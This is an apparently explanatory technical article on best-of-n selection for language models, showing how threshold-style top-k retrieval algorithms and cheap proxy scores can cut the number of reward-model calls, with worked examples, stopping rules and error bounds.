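# Early stopping in best-of-n selection: using a cheap proxy ranking to save reward-model calls

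## What are best-of-n sampling and top-k retrieval?

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's responses without retraining it. A developer samples n responses, called completions, to the same prompt, scores each one with a second model, called a reward model, and keeps the completion with the highest score. Scoring one completion takes one reward-model call. The completions differ because the language model picks each piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so some are better than others. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, links the technique to the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a user's query.

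Plain best-of-n calls the reward model once for each of the n completions. Each call takes a lot of compute because a reward model is usually a large language model itself. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) point out in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* that it often needs as many parameters as the model that wrote the completions. Database researchers have algorithms that find the top few items in a collection without looking up every item. These algorithms might also work for completions if a score that takes little compute could first rank the completions roughly, so that the developer called the reward model only on those near the top.

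### The reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a completion and returns one number. Developers train it on comparisons: annotators see two completions for the same prompt and mark the better one. The usual statistical model is Bradley–Terry, in which the chance that an annotator prefers completion A to completion B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

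A gap of 1 means A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The model is typically a pretrained language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single score.

Adding the same constant to every score leaves all these probabilities unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) therefore explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, that comparisons determine only the differences between scores. As Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) note in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, this means raw scores are not comparable across prompts. For example, a developer can't tell which completion is better from a score of 4.2 on one prompt and 3.1 on another. This isn't a problem for best-of-n because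 it only ranks completions of the same prompt.

### Why a developer may want the top k

Developers often need more than one top completion. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, for example, a developer generates many completions, ranks them with a reward model and trains the original model further on the top ones. Lambert reports that successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt, and describes keeping either the best completion for each prompt or the K highest-scoring completions across all prompts. The second method compares scores across prompts, which Bradley–Terry training does not support, so "top k" is best read as the top k for one prompt.

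Scored samples are also used to build preference pairs, each made of a chosen and a rejected completion, which some training methods learn from directly. The conventional recipe chooses the highest-scoring sample and rejects the lowest. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 and found that this recipe stopped helping and sometimes hurt. A rejected completion about two standard deviations below the mean score worked better than the worst one. Their final recipe chooses the highest-scoring of all n samples and rejects the lowest-scoring of five random samples. This helps save reward-model calls, because finding the rejected completion takes only five calls whatever n is, and only the chosen completion requires a search of all n samples.

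Shortlists can also go to human experts. In the project described in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an AI system screened 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems, and human experts evaluated what passed. The project classed 13 as addressed, five by apparently new solutions and eight by solutions already in the literature. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem, that AI systems can produce candidates faster than experts can check them. Its filter rejects as many invalid solutions as it can while keeping the share of valid solutions it discards below a set limit. A shortlist of fixed length k can't guarantee such a limit, because if there are twelve valid solutions and k is ten, at least two are discarded.

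Some benchmarks also let a system submit k answers and count a success if any one is right. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) drops responses that occur too rarely among the n samples, scores the rest with the reward model, and submits the k with the highest scores. It therefore already uses a signal that takes little compute, how often a response occurs, to decide which responses to score.

### Top-k retrieval

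The database version of the problem comes from *Optimal Aggregation Algorithms for Middleware* by Fagin, Lotem and Naor. A database holds N objects, each with m grades between 0 and 1. An image, for example, might have grades for redness and roundness. A known rule, such as the minimum or the average, combines an object's grades into an overall grade, and the user wants the k objects with the highest overall grades.

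Each grade has its own list, sorted from highest to lowest, which can be read in two ways. Sorted access takes the next entry down the list, while random access looks up a named object's grade directly. The two can require very different amounts of work. If one sorted access takes $c_S$ units of work and one random access takes $c_R$, then a run with $a$ sorted accesses and $b$ random ones takes $a\,c_S + b\,c_R$. The naive algorithm reads every entry of every list, so its work grows in proportion to $N$. The threshold algorithm, which the next section explains, can stop sooner because it keeps an upper limit on how good any unseen object could be.

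Some lists do not allow sorted access. Fagin and colleagues borrow an example in which a user wants restaurants that are good, cheap and close. A review site can list restaurants from best to worst, but the sites that supply prices and distances can provide them only for a restaurant the user names.

Best-of-n sampling fits this restricted case. The proxy score corresponds to the review site. It takes little compute, so the developer computes it for every completion, sorts the completions by score, and reads down the list. The reward model allows only random access, so the developer has to choose a completion and call the model to score it, and can't query for the highest-scoring completion out of a thousand.

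Best-of-n selection fits the top-k retrieval setting imperfectly, for two reasons. First, someone has to generate all n completions and compute their proxy scores before the first sorted access. At best, then, the number of reward-model calls grows more slowly than n, while the work of generation and proxy scoring still grows with n. How much this matters depends on how much compute generating takes relative to scoring. The second and deeper mismatch is in how scores are combined. A restaurant's review rating is part of its overall grade, so a low rating limits how high the grade can go. A completion's place in the top k depends only on its reward-model score, which does not include the proxy, so a low proxy value rules out nothing unless the developer knows something about how the two are related.

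### What can serve as a proxy

A smaller reward model is the obvious candidate for the proxy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters from one model family and found that quality rose with size. A developer could order completions with the 7-billion-parameter model, which needs very roughly a tenth of the computation per completion, before calling the 72-billion-parameter model. The small model needs to reproduce the large model's ranking, including its errors, and benchmark accuracy measures this only indirectly.

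The generator's own confidence takes even less computation to use. Kang and colleagues define "self-certainty" as the average distance between the model's next-token distribution and a uniform one, so that sharply peaked predictions count as confident. This adds almost no computation because the model already produces those distributions while writing. But some confidence measures select poorly. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on competition mathematics questions in which picking the response with the highest average token log-probability became less accurate as the pool grew. Accuracy fell from 75.56% with one response to 65.83% with 80, even though the full pool contained a correct answer for 91.67% of the questions. Kang and colleagues had found that perplexity, which ranks responses in the same order as average log-probability, favoured responses that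 never reached an answer.

*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIFT, a method that scores completions using the generator's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes for each token. SWIFT applies a linear layer to each token's vectors to get a score and a weight, then averages the token scores using those weights. It has roughly 180,000 to 300,000 parameters, depending on the generator, under 0.005% of the size of the reward models it was compared with.

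Cruder rules need no model. Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtues of Brevity*, found that choosing the shortest solution was competitive with majority voting on two hard benchmarks. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the response with the shortest reasoning beat a random one by 2.2% to 15.7% on average on mathematics benchmarks. A format rule might rank completions without a recognisable final answer last.

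Most of this evidence doesn't show whether the proxy score predicts the reward model's score, which a developer needs to know to save reward-model calls. The confidence, hidden-state and length studies instead tested whether the proxy score identifies correct answers.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

| Symbol | Meaning | How the developer gets it | Names in other work |
|---|---|---|---|
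| p | The proxy: a cheap score that only sets the order of calls | Computed for every completion | Confidence score, heuristic |
| r | The reward-model score, which defines the top k | One call per completion | "Proxy reward", "proxy" |
| u | True quality, the thing the developer wants | Usually not observable directly | "Ground truth reward", "true reward" |

The last column can mislead readers of related papers, because some of them use "proxy" for the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the reward model's output the "proxy reward" and contrasts it with an unknown "ground truth reward". *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which is about best-of-n, also uses "proxy" for the reward model, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons". That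 usage makes sense when r is the only stand-in for u. Here, "proxy" means only p, the score that takes less compute and stands in for r, to avoid confusing the two.

A more expensive reward model r does not always track u better than a cheaper proxy p. With Llama-3.1-8B writing 64 completions for each problem in the MATH dataset, Guo and colleagues got 62.6% of problems right by selecting with SWIFT, and 53.4% with the best of the conventional reward models. They had trained SWIFT on 6,000 problems from the same dataset, which presumably helped. Still, p tracks u better than r does in that setting, so a developer who used SWIFT only to reduce calls to the bigger model would use more compute and get worse answers than by selecting with SWIFT alone. Using p to save calls to r only makes sense where r improves the selection.

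### A running example

As an example, suppose one prompt has n = 1,000 completions, with reward-model scores standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Standardising keeps the order of the completions, so the top k stays the same. But it discards the original scale of the scores, so one standard deviation may be a large difference in preference on one prompt and a negligible difference on another.

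Suppose also that the scores follow a normal distribution. Xiao and colleagues use this approximation and illustrate it with 400 completions for each of two prompts, but they note that real scores are often skewed or clustered. The approximation is least reliable in the upper tail, where the top k scores are.

The expected best of n independent draws is then

$$E[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n \, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx,$$

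where φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. It comes to 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The first ten completions buy 1.54 standard deviations over a single average draw, and the last nine hundred buy 0.73. (With k = 10, the cut-off for the shortlist lies at about 2.3.) The flattening does not depend on the normal curve, either. For any continuous distribution of scores, the best of n draws beats a fresh draw with probability n/(n+1), which is 90.9%, 99.0% and 99.9% for the same three pool sizes. Real accuracy figures can flatten too: in *C2* (2026), best-of-n accuracy on a set of hard science questions went from 43.9% with 4 completions to 46.5% with 8 and 47.5% with 16.

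A developer could ignore the proxy, score a random 100 of the 1,000 completions and expect a best score of 2.51, using a tenth of the reward-model calls. A proxy ranking is worth using only if it improves on this baseline by recovering a good part of the 0.73 lost by not scoring all 1,000, or by recovering all of it with some assurance.

The number of reward-model calls needed depends on the guarantee we want and what we assume about the proxy. This number has to be sublinear in n, meaning that the share of completions scored shrinks as n grows. Always scoring the top tenth of the proxy ranking saves 90% of the calls but isn't sublinear, because ten times as many completions would need ten times as many calls. The guarantee might be finding the exact top k with certainty, finding the exact top k with 95% probability, finding completions within some margin of the true top k, or getting a high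 score on average. We might assume a hard limit on how far p can differ from r, rely on a correlation measured on earlier prompts, or make no assumption.

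## How does the threshold algorithm know when to stop?

The threshold algorithm keeps a running upper limit, the threshold, on the grade of any item it has not yet seen, and stops once k of the items it has seen have grades at least that high. It always finds the exact top k and assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. Fagin and colleagues trace the problem to Garlic, an experimental IBM system that queried several databases at once. For example, a search for Beatles albums with red covers combined an unordered set of albums from a conventional database with a list of albums sorted by redness from an image-search system. Three groups found the algorithm independently, and Nepal and Ramakrishna published it first, in 1999. The computing society ACM (2014) announced that Fagin, Lotem and Naor would receive the Gödel Prize, an award in theoretical computer science, for their paper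 on it.

### The algorithm and its proof

Each item has grades $x_1, \dots, x_m$ between 0 and 1, which a rule $t$ combines into an overall grade. The rule must be monotone, meaning that raising an item's grades never lowers its overall grade. The minimum, the average and any weighted sum with non-negative weights are monotone.

1. Read the next entry of every sorted list.
2. For each item that turns up, look up its grades in the other lists and compute its overall grade. Keep the item if it is among the k best so far.
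3. Let $\ell_i$ be the last grade read from list i, and set the threshold to $\tau = t(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m)$.
4. Stop if k items have overall grades of at least τ. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The proof that this works is short. Take any item z that the algorithm has not seen. In every list z lies below the last entry read, so its grade there is at most $\ell_i$, and monotonicity gives $t(z) \le \tau$. Every item y in the final k has $t(y) \ge \tau$. Therefore

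$$t(y) \ge \tau \ge t(z),$$

and z can't displace y. Items that the algorithm saw and dropped had already lost to k others. The stopping condition is therefore a certificate, a proof that nothing left unexamined belongs in the top k.

Suppose the developer has six completions, A to F, and wants the one with the highest value of 0.7p + 0.3r, where p is the proxy score and r is the reward-model score.

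| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| r | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 0.7p + 0.3r | 0.785 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.367 |

Suppose for now that the reward-model scores also come as a sorted list, in the order F, D, B, C, A, E. In the first round, the algorithm reads A from the proxy list and F from the reward list. The threshold is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.962, well above A's combined score of 0.785. In the second round, it reads B and D, and the threshold falls to 0.90, just above B's 0.87. In the third round, it reads C from the proxy list and B again from the reward list. The threshold falls to 0.73, below B's score, so the algorithm stops and returns B without having read E.

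### Fagin's earlier algorithm

An earlier algorithm by Fagin uses a different stopping rule. It reads all the lists in parallel until k items have appeared in every list, then looks up the missing grades of every item it has read and returns the best k. On the six completions it also reads three rounds, because no completion appears in both lists until B does in the third round.

If the lists are independent of each other, a simple calculation gives the depth d at which this happens. An item lies among the first d entries of all m lists with probability $(d/N)^m$, so about $N(d/N)^m$ of the N items do. Setting this equal to k gives

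$$d \approx N^{(m-1)/m}\, k^{1/m}.$$

With a million items and k = 10, that is about 3,200 entries per list for two lists and about 21,500 for three. The algorithm finds matches sooner when the lists agree. If two lists are in exactly opposite order, it finds no item in both until it is halfway down.

The threshold algorithm never reads deeper than Fagin's, which stops once k items have appeared in every list. Each of those items has grades at least as high as the last ones read, so its overall grade is at least τ, and the threshold algorithm has also met its stopping condition. The threshold algorithm can stop much sooner because its stopping point depends on the function t, whereas Fagin's algorithm reads the same entries whatever t is. If t is the maximum, the threshold algorithm needs only k rounds.

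### What instance optimality guarantees

Fagin had proved his algorithm close to the best possible in the worst case, for independent lists and functions that reach 1 only when every grade is 1. Fagin and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every individual database. They call an algorithm B "instance optimal" within a class of algorithms if there are constants c and c′ such that, for every algorithm A in the class and every database D,

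$$\text{cost}(B, D) \le c \cdot \text{cost}(A, D) + c'.$$

The constant c is the optimality ratio. Instance optimality is a demanding standard, and binary search does not meet it. Binary search is optimal in the worst case, needing about log N probes to find an entry in a sorted list of N entries. But for any particular list, an algorithm that happened to look in the right place first would need only one. In effect, the definition compares an algorithm with the shortest possible proof that the answer is right, even if that proof could be found only by luck.

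The paper compares the threshold algorithm only with algorithms that make no "wild guesses", which are lookups of items the algorithm has not yet encountered in any sorted list, because no algorithm is instance optimal for all databases if the comparison includes wild guesses. For example, suppose 2n + 1 items appear in one order in the first list and in reverse order in the second. The first n + 1 entries of each list have grade 1 and the rest have grade 0. If an item's overall grade is the minimum of its two grades, only the item in the middle of both lists has an overall grade of 1. A wild guess could confirm it in two lookups, while any algorithm that looks up only items it has already encountered must make at least n + 1 reads.

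Without them, the threshold algorithm is instance optimal for every monotone t, and its ratio is at most

$$m + m(m-1)\frac{c_R}{c_S},$$

where $c_S$ and $c_R$ are again the costs of a sorted read and a lookup. The formula comes from counting. A competitor that sees a items must make at least a sorted reads, so it spends at least $a\,c_S$. The threshold algorithm stops within a + k rounds, and each round takes m reads and up to m(m − 1) lookups. Dividing one total by the other, and leaving the part that depends only on k to the constant c′, gives the ratio.

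For two lists, the ratio is 4 if a lookup takes as long as a read. But reading the next entry of a sorted array takes well under a microsecond, while a reward model with billions of parameters may need tens of milliseconds to score a completion. If a lookup takes a million times as long as a read, the ratio is about two million. The theorem still holds, but it would also hold for an algorithm that made thousands of times more lookups than necessary, so a developer who mainly wants to limit lookups learns almost nothing from it.

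### The combined algorithm for expensive lookups

The same paper presents a "combined algorithm" that makes lookups sparingly. For every item it has seen, it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the overall grade. The lower bound uses 0 for each missing grade, and the upper bound uses the last grade read from the corresponding list. If a lookup takes h times the resources of a read, the algorithm makes lookups only once every h rounds, and only for the item with the highest upper bound among those that could still enter the top k. It stops when no item outside the current best k has an upper bound above the k-th best lower bound.

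Its optimality ratio for m lists is at most 4m + k, however much work each lookup takes. For two lists and k = 10, that limit is 18. This bound requires that no two items share a grade within a list and that raising any single grade always raises the overall grade.

Choosing which item to look up matters as much as delaying the lookups. Fagin and colleagues construct a three-list database in which one item's upper bound is at least 1.5 after h rounds, while no other item can exceed 1.375. The combined algorithm looks up that item and stops. An algorithm that delays its lookups in the same way, but makes them in the order the items appeared, first makes 6(h − 2) lookups on other items, or 5,988 if h is 1,000.

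Best-of-n selection can't use this guarantee, because the combined algorithm reads down every sorted list. Each read lowers the upper bounds of items whose grades in that list are missing. A reward model supplies no sorted list, so an unscored completion could still have any score up to the maximum. But best-of-n selection can use the rule of looking up the item with the highest upper bound next.

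### One sorted proxy and one reward model

Fagin and colleagues also treat the case in which some lists allow only lookups, as with the restaurant prices and distances. Their change to the algorithm is small: a list that can't be read in order enters the threshold at its ceiling of 1. With one sorted proxy and one reward model, the threshold after reading down to a proxy value of p is

$$\tau = t(p, 1).$$

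For the goal 0.7p + 0.3r, where r is at most 1, an unseen completion can score at most 0.7p + 0.3, with p set to the last proxy score read. The developer has to call the reward model for each completion as it is read from the proxy list.

| Call | Overall grade | Best so far | Threshold for 0.7p + 0.3r | Threshold for r alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.785 | A, 0.785 | 0.965 | 1 |
| B | 0.87 | B, 0.87 | 0.93 | 1 |
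| C | 0.67 | B, 0.87 | 0.79 | 1 |

After three calls, B's 0.87 exceeds the threshold of 0.79, so the search stops. The reward model never scores D, E and F, even though it would give D and F the two highest scores. The proxy values of all three are too low for any value of r to bring them up to B's 0.87.

The call on C was unnecessary. *Evaluating Top-k Queries Over Web-Accessible Databases* (Marian, Bruno and Gravano, 2004) adds a check that skips an item's lookups once its upper bound is no higher than the grades of the current best k. C's proxy value of 0.70 limits it to 0.79 before the reward model scores it, and B already has 0.87, so two calls are enough. With a single proxy list, the check saves only the last call, because the first completion to fail it also ends the search.

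Chang and Hwang (2002) had developed the underlying idea in *Minimal Probing* as a principle of "necessary probes". They studied database queries with conditions that take a lot of work to evaluate and that no index can sort in advance. Their algorithm, MPro, makes a lookup only if it can show that any correct answer requires it, and they prove that this minimizes the total work spent on lookups. In their experiments, MPro could be orders of magnitude faster than looking up everything.

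For a proxy and a reward model, the principle gives a much more useful result than the optimality ratio. Write $s_k$ for the k-th best overall grade in the whole pool. The reward model must be called on any completion with $t(p,1) > s_k$, since a high enough r would put it in the top k. Working down the proxy list calls the reward model only on these completions (ties aside), so no other method that returns the exact top k with their scores can make fewer calls. In the example, the condition is 0.7p + 0.3 > 0.87, or p > 0.814, and only A and B meet it. A developer who doesn't need the scores can sometimes save a few more calls by accepting a completion whose overall grade would be high enough even if r were 0.

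Ties in the proxy values explain how this fits with the poor optimality ratio, which is $1 + c_R/c_S$ for one proxy and one reward model. Suppose 1,000 completions share a proxy value of 1 and only one has a reward-model score of 1. An algorithm that happens to call the reward model on that completion first can stop after one call, because no overall grade can exceed 1, while another algorithm may need 1,000 calls. Confidence scores and small reward models rarely produce exact ties, but a pass-or-fail format check would produce them constantly.

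Since the order of calls is already optimal, cleverer scheduling doesn't help when only one score requires a reward-model call. Marian and colleagues compared three algorithms on synthetic data, and with one sorted source and one lookup source, all three spent the same time on lookups. Differences appeared only with more sources. With three of each and 10,000 items, their algorithm, Upper, substantially outperformed a version of the threshold algorithm that finished all the lookups for one item before starting the next. A developer with several reward models, say one for helpfulness and another for safety, could similarly save calls by dropping a completion after the first model returns a low score.

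Reward models usually score completions in batches, which adds few calls here. Once the stopping condition is true, it stays true, because later calls can't lower the k-th best grade and moving down the proxy list can't raise the threshold. A developer who scores the list in batches of 32 therefore makes at most 31 more calls than one who scores completions one at a time.

### How the savings grow with n

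The classical algorithm can make the number of calls sublinear even if the proxy carries no information about the reward-model score. Suppose p and r are independent, each is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the goal is wp + (1 − w)r. The completions whose overall grade lies within ε of the maximum fill a small triangle with area $\varepsilon^2 / (2w(1-w))$. The k-th best is found where n times this area equals k, which gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{2w(1-w)k/n}$. A completion needs a call if $w(1-p) < \varepsilon$, so the number of calls is about

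$$\frac{n\varepsilon}{w} = \sqrt{\frac{2(1-w)}{w}\,kn}.$$

With w = 0.7 and k = 10, the developer makes roughly 90 calls for 1,000 completions and roughly 900 for 100,000. The number of calls grows with the square root of the number of completions, as does the number of accesses in Fagin's algorithm for two lists. The algorithm saves calls because a low p directly lowers the overall grade, even if p doesn't predict anything.

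The number of calls also depends on how tight the ceiling on r is. If the developer knew only that r was at most 2, the threshold in the six-completion example would be 0.7p + 0.6 and the search would take four calls instead of two. A reward model trained on comparisons typically has no built-in ceiling, and without one the threshold is infinite and the search never stops early. The developer could map the scores into the range from 0 to 1, for example with the logistic function σ. But this changes how much a given difference in r counts relative to a difference in p, so the completion with the highest sum may change too.

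### Accepting nearly the best

A developer may not need the exact top k. For θ > 1, Fagin and colleagues define a θ-approximation as a set of k items such that $\theta\, t(y) \ge t(z)$ for every y in the set and every z outside it. To find one, the algorithm stops as soon as k items have grades of at least τ/θ. The proof is the same as before, with τ/θ in place of τ.

The developer doesn't have to choose θ in advance, because stopping at any point guarantees a factor of τ/β, where β is the k-th best grade so far. After the first call in the example, this factor is 0.965/0.785, or about 1.23, so no completion's overall grade can be more than 1.23 times A's. (B's is 1.11 times A's.) After the second call, the factor is 1.07.

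Factors of this kind make little sense for raw reward-model scores, since only the differences between scores are meaningful. If the best score so far is 2 and the threshold is 3, θ is 1.5, but adding 100 to every score lowers it to about 1.01. An additive margin avoids this problem. The algorithm can stop when the k-th best grade is within a chosen distance of the threshold, which guarantees that no omitted completion is better than a returned one by more than that distance.

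### What happens when only the reward-model score counts

Ordinary best-of-n selection uses r alone as the overall score. This score is still a monotone function of p and r, so the theorems still apply, but the threshold is now t(p, 1) = 1 however far down the proxy list the developer has read. In the example, none of A, B, C, D and E reaches 1, so the developer scores all six completions, and the last one, F, wins with 0.99. Fagin and colleagues note that their variant may have to look at every item.

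The algorithm is instance optimal here too, but this is a weak guarantee. Any correct algorithm would have to score all six completions, since any unscored one might have a score of 1.

Moving weight from p to r shows how the savings disappear. These are the calls needed for the six completions, with the check that skips the last one:

| Goal | Winner | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7p + 0.3r | B | 2 |
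| 0.3p + 0.7r | B | 4 |
| 0.1p + 0.9r | F | 6 |
| r | F | 6 |

Adding weight on p can make the search stop sooner, but it also changes what the search maximizes. A developer who cares only about r and searches for the highest 0.7p + 0.3r saves four calls but gets B, with a reward-model score of 0.80, and misses F.

The classical guarantee is therefore useful when the proxy score is part of what the developer wants. A coding system might rank programs by the share of unit tests they pass plus a bounded reward-model score for readability. The tests count toward the final score, so if a program fails most of them, the algorithm can rule it out without a reward-model call. A length penalty works the same way if the developer does prefer short answers. The guarantee doesn't help when p is the generator's confidence or a smaller reward model's score, because developers don't want those to be high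 for their own sake. Such a proxy may well put the best completion near the top of the list, but that doesn't justify stopping once the algorithm has found it.

Another example from Fagin and colleagues suggests what could provide those grounds. It has three lists, of which only the first allows sorted access, and no two items share a grade within a list. An item's overall grade is the smaller of its first two grades if its third grade is exactly 1, and half the smallest of all three otherwise. The first item read has grades of 1, 0.6 and 1, so its overall grade is 0.6. No other item can have a third grade of 1, so every other overall grade is at most 0.5. An algorithm that used this fact could stop after one read and two lookups. The threshold algorithm instead uses 1 as the limit for unseen grades in the other two lists. If no grade in the first list is below 0.7, its threshold never drops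 below 0.7, and it reads the whole database. A lower limit, justified by something known about the unseen grades, can thus make the search much shorter.

Sometimes an upper bound on the expensive score can be calculated from the way the score is defined. *DoSA* (2026) uses such bounds in a language model's attention step, where the model scores earlier pieces of text, each represented by a "key", by how much they matter for the next piece. The method fully scores a starting set of at least K keys and takes the K-th best score as a cut-off. It then calculates an upper bound for every other key, discards those whose bound falls below the cut-off and scores the rest. This returns the exact top K, because scoring more keys can only raise the K-th best score, so no discarded key could have reached it.

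No comparable formula limits the score a reward model can give a completion that has low confidence or a low score from a smaller model. Any limit would have to come from past data on how p and r differ. *Approximate Top-k Retrieval from Hidden Relations* notes that neither MPro nor the algorithm of Marian and colleagues uses training data this way, and that both require an exact top k. *Top-k on a Budget* (2026) instead puts a confidence interval around each item's proxy score and calls the expensive scorer only when the intervals don't settle whether an item belongs in the top k.

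## What must be known about the proxy before scoring can stop early?

To stop early and still be certain of the exact top k, a developer needs a limit on how far an unscored completion's reward-model score r could exceed its proxy score p. Without such a limit, the developer must score every completion with the reward model. The number of calls saved depends on how tight the limit is and how many completions score close to the k-th best.

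### Why every completion needs a call if nothing links p to r

When only r counts, the threshold of Fagin and colleagues never falls, and no other method does better if nothing links p to r. Suppose a developer has scored 999 of 1,000 completions. The last one might score higher or lower than all the others, so any set the developer returns could be wrong. This is true whichever completion is left until last.

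Accepting a small chance of error barely helps. If a developer scores m of N completions chosen at random, the best one is among them with probability m/N. Wang, Xu and Chan (2026), in *Query-Centric Optimization of AI Workflows via Approximate Query Processing and Proxy Models*, also give the probability of catching all of the top k:

$$P_k(m,N) = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{m-i}{N-i}$$

If the proxy's ranking is effectively random, a 95% chance of scoring the best of 1,000 completions takes 950 reward-model calls, and a 95% chance of scoring all of the top ten takes 995. For a fixed chance of success, the number of calls grows roughly in proportion to the number of completions.

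Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, prove for a closely related problem that no method can follow a good proxy and ignore a bad one without knowing in advance which it has. In best-arm identification, each of several options returns a noisy reward whenever someone tries it, and the aim is to find the option with the highest average reward in as few trials as possible. Yang and colleagues add historical data, which take no trials to collect but may be biased. They construct one case where the data are accurate and another where they mislead. Any reliable method that uses the data to save many trials in the accurate case needs more trials in the misleading case than a method that ignores the data, even if the historical data are unlimited.

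Best-of-n selection tolerates a poor proxy better in one respect, because one reward-model call determines a completion's score, so even the worst order takes only n calls. But the developer still can't safely stop early without a limit on the proxy's bias. LUCB-H, the algorithm that Yang and colleagues propose, takes such a limit for each option as an input.

### The stopping rule for a fixed error limit

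Suppose the developer knows that p and r never differ by more than e for any completion of the prompt. The threshold rule then works again:

1. Sort the completions by p and score the first k.
2. Let s be the k-th best reward-model score so far, and let p′ be the proxy score of the next completion on the list.
3. Stop if s ≥ p′ + e. Otherwise score the next completion and go back to step 2.

Every unscored completion has a proxy score of at most p′, so its reward-model score is at most p′ + e. If s is at least p′ + e, no unscored completion can displace any of the current top k.

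To count the calls, write $s_k$ for the k-th best reward-model score in the whole pool. Each of the true top k has a proxy score of at least $s_k - e$, so the developer has scored all of them by the time the list falls below that value. At that point s equals $s_k$ and the search stops. The developer therefore scores exactly the completions with $p > s_k - e$, ties aside. Each of these has a reward-model score above $s_k - 2e$, which gives

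$$\text{calls} = \#\{p > s_k - e\} \;\le\; \#\{r > s_k - 2e\}.$$

In the running example, the best of the 1,000 scores is about 3.24. For e = 0.5 and k = 1, the developer makes no more calls than there are completions scoring above 2.24, which is about 13. The table also shows the expected number of calls if the proxy's errors are spread evenly between −e and e, and the correlation between p and r in that case.

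| e | Correlation of p and r | Most calls, k = 1 | Expected calls, k = 1 | Most calls, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 3 | 2 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 13 | 5 | 92 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 108 | 26 | 371 |

These are large savings, but they need a very good proxy. Even e = 1, a full standard deviation of the reward-model scores, corresponds to a correlation of 0.87. The limit also has to cover the proxy's worst error, however good the proxy is on average. In the six-completion example from the previous section, F has a proxy score of 0.10 and a reward-model score of 0.99, so e can't be below 0.89 and the developer has to score all six. Random errors with no hard limit need a different calculation.

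For a fixed e and normally distributed scores, the number of calls grows more slowly than the number of completions. With e = 0.5 and k = 1, the maximum rises from about 13 calls for 1,000 completions to 22 for 10,000 and 36 for 100,000. With e = 1, it rises from 108 to about 320 and 860 for the same pool sizes. This slow growth depends on the scores having a thin upper tail. If the generator solves a mathematics problem 30% of the time and the reward model gives all correct solutions nearly the same high score, about 30% of the completions lie within 2e of the best, however many the developer generates. Finding the exact winner could require scoring about 30% of the pool with the reward model, although the developer probably wouldn't care which correct solution came first.

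The additive margin from the previous section helps in such cases. With a margin of η, the search stops as soon as s ≥ p′ + e − η. If η is 2e, the search stops after the first k calls. The developer could skip those calls too, because no candidate outside the top k by proxy score can beat one inside it by more than 2e in reward-model score. Reward-model calls can therefore improve on the proxy's selection by at most 2e per candidate.

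The proof that the answer is right uses only the fact that r is at most p + e, so the proxy must not underrate a good completion by more than e. If it overrates a bad one, it may waste a reward-model call by ranking that completion too high, but the answer is still right. A developer checking a proxy should therefore look hardest at completions that the reward model scores high and the proxy scores low.

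The two scores also have to be on the same scale, which training on comparisons doesn't ensure. For one prompt's completions, a large reward model's scores might be close to a small model's plus some unknown positive constant. One call to the large model reveals that constant to within e. If the first completion has proxy score $p_1$ and reward-model score $r_1$, another completion with proxy score $p$ can't have a reward-model score above $p + (r_1 - p_1) + 2e$, so the developer can use that as the threshold. Not knowing the constant can widen the margin from e to 2e, though later calls may narrow it.

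### Intervals instead of a fixed limit

*Top-k on a Budget* replaces the fixed limit with intervals that the algorithm computes from a "weak oracle", which returns noisy estimates of an item's value. A "strong oracle" returns the exact value. For best-of-n, the weak oracle would be the proxy and the strong oracle would be the reward model. The algorithm aims to return the exact top k with probability at least 1 − δ while making as few strong calls as possible. Weak calls are not counted.

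The weak oracle is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true value, and each query gives an independent estimate. The algorithm can therefore query it N times per item and put a confidence interval around the mean. Quadrupling N makes the interval roughly half as wide.

All n intervals must be right, because a single wrong one could cause the best item to be missed. The paper divides the permitted chance of failure equally among the items. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 items, each interval may fail with probability 0.00005. For normally distributed noise, the half-width must then be 4.06 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. If one weak query has a standard deviation of 0.5, a half-width of 0.25 takes 66 queries per item, or 66,000 in all.

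The paper's simplest algorithm is screen-then-certify (STC). Each item's interval has a lower end L and an upper end U, and the true k-th best value lies between the k-th largest L and the k-th largest U. An item is certainly in the top k if its whole interval is above this range, and certainly out if its whole interval is below it. STC makes a strong call on every remaining item, and the paper calls these items the "ambiguous set".

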